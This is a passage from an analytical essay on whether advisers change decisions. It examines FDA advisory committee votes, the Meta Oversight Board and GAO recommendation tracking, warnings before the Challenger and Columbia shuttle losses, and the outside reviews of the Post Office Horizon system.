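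Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for the agreement they found. The committees may persuade the agency, they may predict what it was going to do, or the agency may arrange the meeting to get the answer it wants. Chaudhry and colleagues provide limited evidence on the third explanation. About half the voting members in the meetings they studied were temporary, brought in for a particular session. The majority view of the temporary members matched the agency's later action in 88 per cent of meetings, compared with 81 per cent for permanent members, but this gap could easily be due to chance.

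Lavertu and Weimer (2011), in *Federal Advisory Committees, Policy Expertise, and the Approval of Drugs*, used FDA decisions on drugs and devices from 1997 to 2006 to estimate how the agency's behaviour changed with the share of committee members voting for approval. When the share was larger, drugs were more likely to be approved, and both drugs and devices were approved sooner. This would be expected if the FDA gave weight to its committees' advice, since a 12 to 1 vote is a stronger signal than a 7 to 6 vote. But excellent trial results would also persuade more committee members and more FDA staff, and so lead to faster approval, even if neither group influenced the other. To rule this out, a researcher would have to know how strongly the staff favoured the drug before the meeting.

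Zhang and colleagues found that the agency departed more often from the advice of divided committees, which can be read in the same two ways. They found no link between these departures and media coverage. If publicity made committees harder to overrule, the agency might have been expected to depart from their advice less often in cases that reporters followed, although reporters probably also prefer cases where a dispute is likely.

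A better test would use something that changes a committee's advice without changing the drug. The FDA made such a change in 2007, when it had committee members vote at the same time instead of aloud, one after another. *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* compares transcripts of 563 meetings from before and after the change, held between 1999 and 2016. Unanimous results fell from around 45 per cent of votes to 26 per cent. Members also covered a wider range of topics before voting, directed a larger share of their questions to each other and spoke for more equal amounts of time. They could no longer wait to see how colleagues voted, so they had more reason to find out beforehand what the others knew.

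The drugs that committees recommended under the new rule were less likely to be withdrawn later or to need the FDA's most prominent safety warning, even though committees recommended a slightly larger share of drugs than before. The voting procedure may well affect the quality of the advice, although other things also changed at the FDA after 2007. The study doesn't establish how far better advice changed the agency's decisions. The share of drugs approved also rose slightly, but this is only weak evidence that the advice influenced the FDA's decisions.

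Whether a high agreement rate is good news also depends on the quality of the advice. Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, cite a federal database in which the FDA fully follows its committees' recommendations 84 per cent of the time and partly follows another 10 per cent. They used transcripts from 2007 to 2020 to estimate how often each of 15 committees would reach the right answer. Seven did so more than 80 per cent of the time and four less than half the time. The poor performers erred because their members' preferences leaned too far one way, not because they lacked information. A committee might, for example, be very good at approving good products but poor at rejecting bad ones. These estimates rest on a model of how members learn during a meeting, not on what later happened to patients. If they are roughly right, the agency should sometimes disagree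 with its committees, and more often with some than with others.

### Aducanumab, a committee overruled

In November 2020, 10 of the 11 members of an FDA committee voted against aducanumab (Aduhelm), Biogen's proposed treatment for Alzheimer's disease, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee*. Several members also told the agency that its relationship with Biogen looked too friendly.

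The FDA approved the drug in June 2021 through accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a drug before anyone has confirmed that it benefits patients. The approval relies instead on a surrogate, a measurement that experts expect to predict that benefit, in this case the drug's effect on beta amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. Pink Sheet's *US FDA, Advisory Committees Rarely Disagree* reports that one committee member asked why the agency had given so little justification for relying on this surrogate after FDA staff had expressly disavowed accelerated approval at the meeting. The committee had in effect advised on a different question from the one the agency decided.

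Three members resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, said it might be the worst approval decision he could remember the FDA making.

The FDA's review documents dispute the committee's conclusions at length, including its handling of the statistics, according to Citeline's *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong*. Unusually, the reviewers cited data from two other experimental Alzheimer's drugs in support of aducanumab. Daval and colleagues, in an earlier study, thought that this rebuttal could be a model for other cases, because the FDA rarely explains in detail why it has approved a drug that a committee opposed. Craven (2022), in *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased*, lists nine other drugs that the agency approved after a negative vote between 2011 and 2020.

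The dispute continued after the approval. In December 2022 the staffs of two committees of the House of Representatives published an investigation into what they called the FDA's "atypical review process" for the drug. Biogen stopped selling it in 2024. The agency clearly lost some trust by overruling a nearly unanimous advisory committee, though neither event proves that the advisory committee was right about the science.

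### The choice of whether to ask

After the aducanumab decision, Kesselheim and his co-authors examined how often the FDA consulted an advisory committee. Committees had reviewed 55 per cent of the new drugs approved in 2010, 59 per cent in 2011, 8 per cent in 2020 and 6 per cent in 2021, as Carome (2022) reports in *Outrage of the Month*. This fall reversed an earlier rise. Ma and colleagues, whose count differs a little, put the share at 33 per cent for 2001 to 2005 and 41 per cent for 2006 to 2010.

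An agency's power to decide whether to consult a committee can matter more than its power to reject the committee's advice. Overruling a committee means acting against a public vote, which the agency can avoid by never convening the committee. The agreement rate leaves out decisions made without consulting a committee. Suppose an agency has 50 drugs to consider, and a committee would oppose ten of them. If the agency sends the committee only five drugs, all of which it expects the committee to support, it can report perfect agreement while avoiding all ten objections.

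There is little sign that the FDA has selected cases this crudely. Ma and colleagues found that from 2001 to 2010 committees endorsed roughly three-quarters of drugs, about the same proportion as the agency approved overall. They took this as evidence that the agency was not sending only easy cases. Daval and colleagues found that agreement stayed fairly steady while the number of drug committee meetings fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. The possible reasons they suggest for the fall include the resources needed to prepare for meetings, greater selectivity and more reliance on the agency's own reviewers. The pandemic may have contributed, though the agency could hold meetings online.

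When the agency approved a drug after a negative vote, it usually had not consulted the committee again, even when years had passed and there may have been new data to discuss. In those cases the committee influenced only the timing of the approval, if it had any influence at all.

American law already requires the FDA to consult an advisory committee before approving a drug with an active ingredient that is new to the market, or to give a written summary of why it did not. But the reasons have tended to be broad, and Kesselheim's group wants the agency to publish criteria in advance so that outsiders can judge each choice against them. Carome, writing for the advocacy group Public Citizen, wants Congress to limit the agency's discretion instead. Published criteria seem the more modest remedy, but they would at least show when the agency had departed from its own rules.

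### The FDA's committees in 2025 and 2026

The agency's use of committees then fell much further. Worst Pills, Best Pills, a Public Citizen publication, counted 38 meetings across all the FDA's committees in 2024 and 11 between January and 6 November 2025. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the agency's drug centre, said he was considering ending meetings about individual drugs, which he thought were redundant and took a lot of work. He later appeared to back away from this idea, and he left the agency in November.

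The FDA also disagreed with its committees more often in 2025, in three of seven cases, compared with 16 per cent of cases from 2020 to 2024, according to an analysis by the investment bank Jefferies reported in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. The agency approved two drugs that committees had opposed, Zusduri and Blenrep, and rejected one that a committee had backed. Seven cases are too few to establish a change of policy. If the true rate of disagreement had stayed at 16 per cent, there would still be about a 9 per cent chance of three or more disagreements in seven cases.

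In the summer of 2025 the FDA tried another format, the expert panel. One panel discussed common antidepressants during pregnancy and another hormone treatment for menopause. Medical experts and others who follow the agency criticised both as one-sided. An organisation that can assemble a new group for each topic has even more control over the advice than one that decides when to consult a standing committee, and the studies of committee votes do not cover such groups.

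No committee met to discuss a drug between July 2025 and 30 April 2026. Fierce Biotech's *FDA to end 9-month advisory committee drought* reports that during the gap a senior FDA official complained to reporters that meetings were slow and costly, that companies put great effort into choosing the public speakers, and that some committee members had not done the reading. Members who haven't read the evidence are unlikely to tell the agency anything new. But the government caused some of the weakness itself. An agency insider told BioSpace that a hiring freeze had stopped the FDA from recruiting specialists for a May 2025 meeting on four cancer applications.

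When the meetings resumed, the first committee voted 6–3 against one AstraZeneca cancer drug, camizestrant, and 7–1 for a new use of another, Truqap (McKenzie, *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial*). Marty Makary, the commissioner who had cut back the committees, left in May. His temporary successor, Kyle Diamantas, said publicly that he wanted more of them. In BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms*, a former FDA official credited the change of leadership for two meetings that followed in July, but noted that the committee concerned had only four standing members at the time. The agency could name the other participants as late as two days before the meetings.

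One of those July meetings came closer than most to testing whether a committee can sway the agency. FDA reviewers had written beforehand that the main trial of RP1, a melanoma treatment the agency had already rejected twice, was "not interpretable". BioSpace's *Chaotic adcomms threaten to derail FDA’s bid to renew trust* reports that the committee nevertheless voted 10–3 for approval. Approval soon after that vote would be better evidence that the committee had persuaded the agency than approval of a drug the staff had favoured from the start. Even then, the new leadership might have approved RP1 without a committee. The agency's 2 August deadline passed without a decision.

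Another committee narrowly supported wider use of four peptides that month, despite a lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or effective. Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, calls the vote a victory for the agenda of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. A decision matching that vote would count as agreement, but it would be weak evidence that the committee had changed anyone's mind.

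At the end of September, the FDA began a national search for new committee members. On 1 December, Sara Brenner became acting commissioner for the second time (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*). The agency's use of committees changed a lot under Makary and again under Diamantas, so after another change of leader it is hard to predict how often it will ask for advice in 2027.

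### Counting recommendations

Researchers can compare a committee's vote on a drug with the single decision that follows. Other advisers make long lists of recommendations, so researchers usually measure uptake, or how many are adopted. This requires a judgment about what counts as adopting a recommendation.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, receives both binding rulings and advice from its Oversight Board. When the board rules on whether a particular post should stay up, Meta has to comply unless doing so would break the law. The board's recommendations about Meta's wider policies are advisory, although the company has undertaken to answer them publicly. A high rate of compliance with rulings on posts does not show how Meta treats the policy recommendations, which could affect far more users.

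The board tracks what happens to its recommendations. It puts them in one category if published information shows that Meta has carried them out, in another if Meta only says it has, and in a third if progress is partial. Combining all three will make the board look much more influential than counting only the first. Meta also says in some replies that it already does what the board recommends. If that is true, the recommendation may describe good practice but did not cause it.

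The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, runs a similar public tracker. Its staff follow up each recommendation and mark it as open, implemented or closed without implementation. The office's main yearly measure covers recommendations made four years earlier, because it has found that agencies seldom act on a recommendation after four years. With a one-year limit, like the one Zhang and colleagues used for the FDA, the office would count slow reforms as failures.

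Both bodies judge the response to their own advice, and the GAO reports its rate as a measure of its own performance. This is probably better than leaving the count to the organisation under review, as when OpenAI recorded which outside recommendations on gpt-oss it had adopted. But it gives advisers a reason to prefer recommendations that are easy to accept. An adviser who asks for ten small changes and gets nine will have a better rate than one who is refused a single unwelcome change, or one who asks for two changes and gets the one that mattered.

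## Accident inquiries and launch decisions at NASA

Accident investigators can often establish how far up an organisation a warning went and who stopped it, because they read the e-mails and question the people who wrote them. A count of adopted recommendations can't show this. NASA, the American space agency, lost the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, each with a crew of seven. After both accidents, outside investigators published long accounts of who had advised what.

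Most of the people who gave warnings were engineers at NASA or its contractors, and some worked for the company that made the parts they were worried about. They were less independent than an outside panel, but they had no authority to decide on a launch or change a flight plan, so they had to persuade someone who did.

### The warning before Challenger

NASA reviewed each shuttle launch at four levels. Contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready, and project managers at NASA's field centres checked the certificates. The review then went to the programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, and finally to the head of space flight, Jesse Moore. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA had followed this procedure for Challenger, but that neither Aldrich nor Moore had learned through it the extent of the problems with the booster rockets' seals.

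The seals were rubber O-rings in the joints of the boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol made. Since 1982 NASA had classed the O-rings as parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle. After a 1985 flight damaged a seal, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, placed a formal constraint on further launches. He then waived it for six launches in a row.

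On 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard that the temperature in Florida would be about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time the next morning. They feared that cold rubber seals would move into place too slowly to hold back the hot gas. In a teleconference that evening, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching with the seals below 53°F (12°C), the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. On that flight, soot had got past the first of the two seals in a joint.

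NASA's managers at Marshall disputed the reasoning, arguing that cold might not be the cause because soot had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, answered that the colder flight had left much more soot, but he could not quantify his concern when asked. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

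Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes off the call and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers, and at about 11 p.m. Thiokol recommended a launch. Stanley Reinartz, a Marshall manager, asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke. Challenger took off late the next morning and broke apart 73 seconds later.

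This launch would count as agreement in a comparison of advice with decisions, because NASA followed Thiokol's final recommendation. But the engineers' first recommendation had nearly stopped the launch. Hardy's refusal to overrule the contractor gave Thiokol something like a veto, and when an adviser has a veto, anyone who wants a different decision has to get the advice changed.

The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Mulloy denied having told them to reconsider, and Mason testified that the remarks from Marshall made little difference to him. Lund's explanation fits both accounts. He said that Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that a booster was ready to fly, but that night his team had slipped into trying to prove that it would fail, and they couldn't. Probably nobody could have proved it. Richard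 Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that five of the joints held the next morning, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong. In the worked example earlier, a delay was worthwhile once the chance of a flaw passed 12.5 per cent, but a manager who demands proof of failure raises that threshold to nearly 100 per cent.

### Who heard about it

Reinartz chose not to tell Aldrich about the dispute. Late that night Mulloy telephoned Aldrich about rough seas, which might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but did not mention the seals. Mulloy testified that the question was for his level to decide and that he and his colleagues had resolved it. Aldrich, Moore, the launch director and the head of the Kennedy Space Center all told the commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The advice therefore never reached anyone who might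 have used a veto, one of the five routes through which a review can change a decision.

The commission thought it highly unlikely that the decision-makers would have launched if they had known everything. That conclusion rests partly on what officials said afterwards, and after seven deaths few people would testify that they would have launched anyway. The testimony of William Lucas, Marshall's director, is another reason for caution. He said he would have objected if he had known that Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch almost unanimously. Under further questioning, he agreed that he had heard on the morning of the launch that some people at Thiokol had at first recommended waiting for 53°F. But he had also seen the signed reversal, and he told nobody above him. If Reinartz had given Aldrich the same account, with the dispute described as settled, it might have made little difference.

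Another contractor, Rockwell, warned NASA that morning about ice on the launch pad. Rockwell had built the orbiter (the winged part of the shuttle that carries the crew) and feared that the ice might fly up and damage its heat shield. Rocco Petrone, the head of Rockwell's shuttle division, told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell did not think it safe to launch. The message was weaker by the time it reached the meeting. One manager recalled saying that Rockwell could not assure that it was safe to fly. Aldrich recalled hearing that Rockwell would not give an unqualified yes, but noted that nobody had asked him to stop the launch. The commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous and also criticised NASA for not taking the ice seriously enough.

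The ice played no part in the accident. Thiokol's engineers gave a clear recommendation that specified a temperature, and their managers withdrew it. Rockwell's managers never gave a clear recommendation, so NASA never had to overrule one. A general on the commission complained that in the launch conferences he knew, people had to answer "go" or "no-go" and could not say "maybe". But Rockwell's engineers probably did not know enough about the ice to give either answer.

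### Three requests for pictures of Columbia

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. According to a case study by NASA (2013), a piece of insulating foam about two feet long broke off the external fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and hit the underside of the left wing at more than 400 miles per hour. It struck near the panels of reinforced carbon that protect the wing's front edge from the heat of re-entry.

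Engineers saw the foam strike on film the day after Columbia's launch, but no camera had a clear view of the damage. Military equipment could have photographed the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three separate requests for pictures in its *Report Volume I* (2003), whose day-by-day account of what followed the strike was reprinted by Spaceflight Now.

| Date | Who asked | Whom they asked | What happened |
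|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January | Bob Page, head of the group that studied launch film | Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center | Hale called a military representative on 22 January |
| 21 January | Bob White, a contractor's manager, for his engineers | Lambert Austin, head of shuttle integration at Johnson Space Center | Austin asked the military what a request would involve |
| 21 January | Rodney Rocha, for the team assessing the damage | Paul Shack, a manager in Rocha's own engineering directorate | Shack replied the next day that the orbiter's managers wanted no outside pictures |

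Neither Hale nor Austin had first asked Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, the group in charge of the flight. When she learned of the calls on 22 January, she asked several managers whether they had a "requirement" for pictures. None did, but she never asked the team that was analysing the strike. NASA withdrew its request to the military within 90 minutes of making it, saying it had found resources of its own.

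Ham did not seek pictures because turning the shuttle to face the cameras would interrupt the science experiments, and earlier pictures had not been very sharp. According to one person's notes, she also said that nothing could be done about any damage they found. But nobody in the flight's chain of command had the security clearance to know how good the pictures would be, and the board found no sign that anyone had tried to find out.

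Rocha's team took the cancellation as an answer to its own request, although Ham had been responding mainly to the calls by Hale and Austin. A contractor's manager told the team that only a "mandatory need" would justify pictures. When the board later asked team members what that meant, most of them shrugged. As at Thiokol, the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, and here they had to show evidence of bad damage before they could get the pictures they needed to assess it.

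The team also held back from pressing its request for pictures. Rocha wrote an e-mail calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", but showed it to a colleague instead of sending it because he didn't want to jump the chain of command. The next day, a flight operations official offered to seek the pictures through her own channels. Rocha declined because he thought the programme's managers would refuse again. The team considered including a slide about the request in its briefing but decided against it.

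### The assessment that the managers received

On 24 January the team presented its analysis to Don McCormack, who ran the flight's engineering support room. They had used a formula called Crater to estimate how deep the foam had gone into the heat-resistant tiles. Engineers had tested Crater on pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, but the piece that hit Columbia measured about 1,200. Crater predicted that the foam had gone all the way through the tiles. The team discounted this because Crater had overestimated damage in the small-scale tests, and because tiles are stronger near the base. They stressed that they were uncertain where the foam had hit, but concluded that they had found no threat to the flight.

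An hour later, McCormack summarised this aloud to the Mission Management Team, without the charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty". Ham asked whether the damage would mean only repairs after landing, and McCormack agreed. Nobody asked a technical question, and the official minutes left out the foam. Three days later a manager asked several engineers, including Rocha, whether they accepted that there was no safety problem. They all said yes, though most of the team and most of the centre's structural engineers still wanted pictures. Columbia broke up on 1 February as it returned to Earth.

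The managers acted in line with the formal advice, as they had before Challenger. This time the advisers themselves had reached the wrong conclusion, using a tool that didn't suit the problem and without the evidence they had asked for. An outside reviewer with limited access can be in the same position, and the decision-maker may then hear the conclusion without hearing how limited the review was.

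Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who led the board, testified that nobody knew whether pictures would have saved the crew (Furniss, 2003). But the board found that managers had convinced themselves, without any study, that nothing could be done for a damaged shuttle.

### Safety staff who depended on the programme

Some of NASA's safety staff attended the meetings about the foam, and the board describes them as "present but passive". Bryan O'Connor, the agency's highest-ranking safety official, heard about the possible request for pictures and left the decision to the shuttle's managers. A safety contractor asked whether the analysis was adequate, was told that it was, and did not inquire further.

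The Columbia Accident Investigation Board traces this passivity partly to funding and authority. The Challenger commission had recommended a safety office with direct authority throughout NASA and independence from the programmes it oversaw. NASA set up a headquarters office in July 1986 but withheld the direct authority, and the safety offices at its field centres still got their funds from other programmes. In 1990 the General Accounting Office (GAO) found that these offices got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee. It recommended central funding, which NASA had still not introduced in 2003. At Johnson Space Center one official held four safety roles across the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters, which left nobody to check his judgement.

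The board found that NASA's safety staff were dependent and passive, and concluded that their dependence made them passive. This is plausible, but the staff may also have kept quiet because they agreed with everyone else that foam was harmless. The board had no comparison that could test its explanation, whereas in Gujarat an experiment could test how a similar conflict of interest affected auditors' reports.

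Independent reviewers did not always find problems with the shuttle programme. In 1996 the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress had created to advise NASA, reviewed a plan to hand much of the shuttle's operation to a single contractor and found no unacceptable new risk. In 1999 another review team warned that cost-cutting was eroding the programme's ability to manage risk and that the safety organisation was not independent enough. In 2002 a task force proposed giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" needed for each launch, so that it could stop any flight.

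The board thought the "third key" imperfect but agreed that safety staff needed the power to halt preparations. It wanted an independent technical authority to be responsible for the safety requirements and decide on every waiver, so that a project manager could no longer waive his own constraint, as Mulloy had done six times. This would take part of the decision away from the programme's managers, a much larger change than giving them better advice.

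The board used as models the Navy's submarine programmes and the Aerospace Corporation, a research centre that checks Air Force rockets and verifies by letter that each is ready. According to the board, Air Force launches with this check failed 2.9 per cent of the time, compared with 14.6 per cent for commercial launches. The board credits the checks with a large reduction in engineering errors. But the Air Force and commercial companies may have differed in their rockets, budgets and tolerance for delay, so the review may not explain the whole gap.

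### An outside panel checks the repairs

The board made 29 recommendations and wanted NASA to carry out 15 of them before the shuttle flew again. Sean O'Keefe, then NASA's administrator, appointed an outside panel, the Return to Flight Task Group, to judge whether the agency had done so, according to a later article in Spaceflight Now. Two former astronauts, Thomas Stafford and Richard Covey, led the panel.

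At its last public meeting, on 27 June 2005, the panel judged that NASA had fully met 12 of the 15. The other three concerned the danger that had destroyed Columbia. NASA had not eliminated dangerous foam loss from the tank, had not done enough to harden the orbiter against impacts, and had not developed reliable ways to repair the heat shield in orbit, according to *Independent Task Group Stands Down, Members Criticize NASA's Return to Flight Work*.

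The panel did not treat these gaps as a reason to keep the shuttle grounded. In its final report, the Return to Flight Task Group wrote that the gaps "should not imply that the Space Shuttle is unsafe". Members told Harwood (2005), in *Board*, that the wording of the recommendations and a better understanding of debris explained the shortfall as much as any lack of effort did. The panel's chairman said he would be willing to fly on the next mission. According to the Los Angeles Times (2005), the panel also thought that progress on debris had made repair methods less urgent.

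The review was better timed than many, because the panel planned to give its findings to the new administrator, Michael Griffin, the next day, just before a two-day meeting on whether to fly in July. SpaceNews noted that the decision remained his. The panel's outside experts had said publicly that NASA had not met three important recommendations, but they had also assured him that he could reasonably launch. NASA launched Discovery in July.

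The tank shed foam again. NASA officials judged several pieces too large to be safe, although the tank's engineers had expected nothing bigger than a marshmallow. Discovery landed safely. In its final report, published on 17 August, the panel wrote that the tank would always shed debris, perhaps in pieces big enough to do critical damage.

Seven members added a dissenting note on what the panel's scores left out. Crippen, Daniel and colleagues (2005), in *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, wrote that the item-by-item assessments might give an incomplete picture by emphasising what had been accomplished. Members also complained that NASA's senior leaders had signalled that rigorous programme management was not required. The uptake rate of 12 in 15, or 80 per cent, does not show how important the three missing recommendations were. The panel could report on each recommendation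 it was given, but its table did not cover whether NASA's managers had become more willing to hear bad news.

### What a safe landing proves

Discovery's safe return did not show whether Griffin had been right to launch. Suppose a manager puts the chance of losing the shuttle on one flight at 1 in 200, an engineer puts it at 1 in 20, and an observer thinks each equally likely to be right. The shuttle then lands safely, which the manager had thought 99.5 per cent likely and the engineer 95 per cent. The observer should now give the manager about a 51 per cent chance of being right. It would take about 50 safe flights in a row to make the manager's figure ten times as likely to be right as the engineer's.

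The tank's engineers could learn much more about it from the foam that came off Discovery than from the shuttle's safe landing. They had predicted that small pieces would come off, but large ones did, so they had misunderstood the tank whether or not a piece hit anything.

NASA had already relied too much on safe landings as evidence that foam was not dangerous. After a piece of foam came off the tank on a flight in 2002, NASA justified launching again partly on the grounds that foam had never endangered a shuttle in 112 flights. During Columbia's last mission, Ham reread that argument and told her boss by e-mail that it "was lousy then and still is". She was thinking mainly about whether the foam problem would delay the next launch.

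### What inquiries leave out

The Columbia board traced a request for pictures from person to person, sometimes minute by minute, and found that it stopped with a manager who did not know who had made it. The best of this evidence, such as the logs, the meeting transcripts and Rocha's unsent e-mail, dates from before anyone knew the outcome. The accounts people later gave investigators of their own thinking deserve less weight.

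Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge the early evidence. The board listed eight "missed opportunities" to discover the damage, including an e-mail from Rocha that nobody answered. Engineers working on flights that landed safely must have sent unanswered e-mails too, but no investigator has looked for them. Before Challenger, soot had got past the seal on a flight at 75°F. This was a reasonable objection to Thiokol's argument about cold, but it is hard to weigh fairly once the outcome is known.

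The two inquiries are also less separate than they seem. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied Challenger and described a "normalization of deviance", in which people gradually accept faults that once alarmed them. She then largely wrote the chapter of the Columbia report that describes the same pattern, according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006). She may well be right about both accidents, but her own finding in the second case supports her theory less than the same finding would from someone who had never heard of it.

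A more basic problem is that inquiries mostly follow disasters. Suppose engineers object strongly before 30 launches. Managers delay 20 of them and go ahead with the other ten, one of which ends in an accident. The inquiry will examine one correct objection that managers overruled. Nobody will study the nine objections that managers overruled without harm, or ask how many of the 20 delays were necessary.

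NASA called off an attempt to launch Challenger on 27 January because of high crosswinds. Managers immediately accepted the advice to delay, which moved the launch to the next morning, when it was freezing. The commission's report mentions this decision only because Challenger was destroyed during that launch.

*Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* quotes Gehman as saying that the report would have been thicker if the board had spent its seven months on the good things NASA does. Nobody wrote that report, and there is no comparable account of how often a manager listened to a worried engineer and waited on the more than one hundred shuttle flights before Columbia was lost.

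## Parallel reviews and who was allowed to read them

NASA's engineers gave many of their warnings aloud or in short e-mails, and managers softened or dropped them on the way up. Between 2012 and 2016, the British Post Office received three sets of long written reviews by outsiders that dealt with whether anyone could rely on the figures from Horizon, the computer system that kept its branches' accounts. Very few people got to read the most damaging findings, even though such reviews ought to be harder to lose than spoken warnings or short e-mails.

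The Post Office had used data from its Horizon system to prosecute the people who ran its branches. Incorrect Horizon data led to the wrongful conviction of 700 of them for theft and fraud between 1999 and 2015, according to BBC News' *Ex-Post Office chair denies hiding key Horizon report*. The reviews were parallel because the Post Office was investigating the same complaints itself and defending the convictions.

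### How a computer error became a debt

In *A Review on behalf of the Chairman of Post Office Limited*, Jonathan Swift (2016) described how the business worked. The Post Office had about 11,500 branches but ran only some 350 itself. Independent business people called sub-postmasters ran the rest, often inside a shop, and had to account for the Post Office cash and stock they held. The technology company Fujitsu supplied Horizon, which reached every branch between 1999 and 2002 and later handled more than six million transactions each working day.

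Under English law, an agent who hands over an account is bound by it unless he can show that it is wrong. Horizon produced the sub-postmasters' accounts, so if it recorded £20,000 more than a sub-postmaster could find in his branch, he owed the difference unless he could prove a mistake. He often lacked the data to do so. In Lepton, for example, Horizon automatically reversed a transaction after a system failure, and the sub-postmaster said he had not reversed it. Helen Rose, who looked into the case in 2013, had to discuss it in detail with Fujitsu to establish what had happened, because only the raw data showed that the reversal was automatic.

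Some sub-postmasters entered false figures to hide a gap they couldn't explain. This was probably a crime, and it made the original cause much harder to find.

A shortfall in a branch's accounts was weaker evidence against the sub-postmaster if Fujitsu's staff could change those accounts from their own offices without the sub-postmaster's knowledge.

### What Second Sight could and could not see

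In 2012, after members of Parliament took up the complaints, the Post Office engaged Second Sight, a small firm of forensic accountants run by Ron Warmington and Ian Henderson. In their interim report, they said they had found no evidence of systemic problems with the software. They also described two bugs, one affecting 62 branches and the other 14. The Post Office then opened a mediation scheme, and 150 sub-postmasters applied. Its staff investigated each case, and Second Sight reviewed their work and gave its own opinion.

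Second Sight went further in a later report, to which the Post Office replied in April 2015. Warmington and Henderson now believed that Fujitsu or the Post Office had been able to alter branch records directly without the sub-postmaster knowing, and might still be able to. They relied partly on documents from 2008 and 2010 in which Fujitsu and the Post Office discussed correcting live branch data. They had also asked for the 2008 e-mails of Post Office staff at Fujitsu's Bracknell site, where a sub-postmaster said he had watched someone change a branch's figures, but the Post Office gave them e-mails from only one month.

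The Post Office replied that the documents were inaccurate. It said Horizon allowed only additions to the records, and that the sub-postmaster could see these additions. Second Sight had no good way to settle the argument. About ten months earlier, the accountancy firm Deloitte had given the Post Office a much clearer account of Fujitsu's powers, but Second Sight had not seen it. Warmington and Henderson's conclusion was roughly right, but the Post Office could easily dispute it because their evidence was poor.

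### Deloitte's findings in 2014

The Post Office had asked Deloitte to examine how Horizon worked and what controls it had. Deloitte read technical documents and talked to staff at both companies but did not test the system. It wrote a report in May and June 2014 and a shorter "Board Briefing".

They described an emergency tool, the balancing transaction, that let a few people at Fujitsu add an entry to a branch's ledger. The entry changed the branch's balance and did not need the sub-postmaster's acceptance. Post Office staff told Deloitte that sub-postmasters could see these entries in their own reports.

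Deloitte also found that some administrators at Fujitsu could delete data from the audit store, the sealed archive meant to keep a true record of every transaction for seven years. In principle they could also replace a sealed set of transactions with another, but they would have to fake its digital signature, which a proper check could detect. Deloitte found no specific control to stop an authorised administrator from doing this. According to the briefing, the Post Office had understood otherwise.

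Staff told Deloitte that Fujitsu had used the balancing tool once since 2008, in 2010. Deloitte did not check this and received no figure for the years before 2008, although Horizon had been running since 1999.

In January 2015 the Post Office published a response to a parliamentary debate about Horizon. It told MPs that neither branches, the Post Office nor Fujitsu could edit, manipulate or remove data once it was recorded in a branch's accounts. Swift later called this response incomplete, and a similar assurance from Fujitsu simply incorrect. He rejected a narrow defence of part of the response, that a balancing transaction adds a line and leaves the existing ones alone, because the whole purpose of the tool was to change a branch's balance without anyone's approval.

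At best, whoever drafted the response had not read Deloitte's report. That would excuse only the claim about deleting data, because Swift wrote that the Post Office had always known about balancing transactions.

### The question put to Jonathan Swift

In September 2015 Lucy Neville-Rolfe, the minister responsible for the Post Office, wrote to its incoming chairman, Tim Parker. She asked him to determine whether further action was needed on concerns about Horizon, including the fear that it had caused miscarriages of justice. According to Swift's witness statement to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024), the company instructed him and a junior barrister, Christopher Knight, in October to assist Parker. Swift had been First Treasury Counsel, the government's senior barrister in civil cases, but had since returned to general practice.

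The question changed between the minister's letter and Swift's instructions. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Transcript (03/07/2024)* (2024), which records Parker's evidence, includes notes that the company's legal department circulated before Parker met the general counsel, Jane MacLeod. According to the notes, a review meant to give the minister's department confidence would be credible if someone independent carried it out logically against a stated objective, and if the minister's request was unclear, Parker should put his own understanding of it in writing, or "rewrite the exam question".

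MacLeod and a colleague, Rodric Williams, then drafted instructions that asked whether the company's processes for handling the complaints had been reasonable and appropriate. A reviewer could answer yes without finding out whether Horizon worked. Counsel to the inquiry suggested to Parker that this was a shift away from the minister's open question. Parker agreed that it looked that way with hindsight, but said that at the time the brief had seemed reasonable and broad enough for a good investigator to cover most of the important points.

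This has some merit, because Swift went beyond the narrow wording. He told the company that he had concentrated on what more it could reasonably do, and he looked at the software, the prosecutions and the support for sub-postmasters. The framing probably had more effect on the choice of reviewer. Parker said he had picked a barrister over a technical specialist partly because the review was about responding to complaints.

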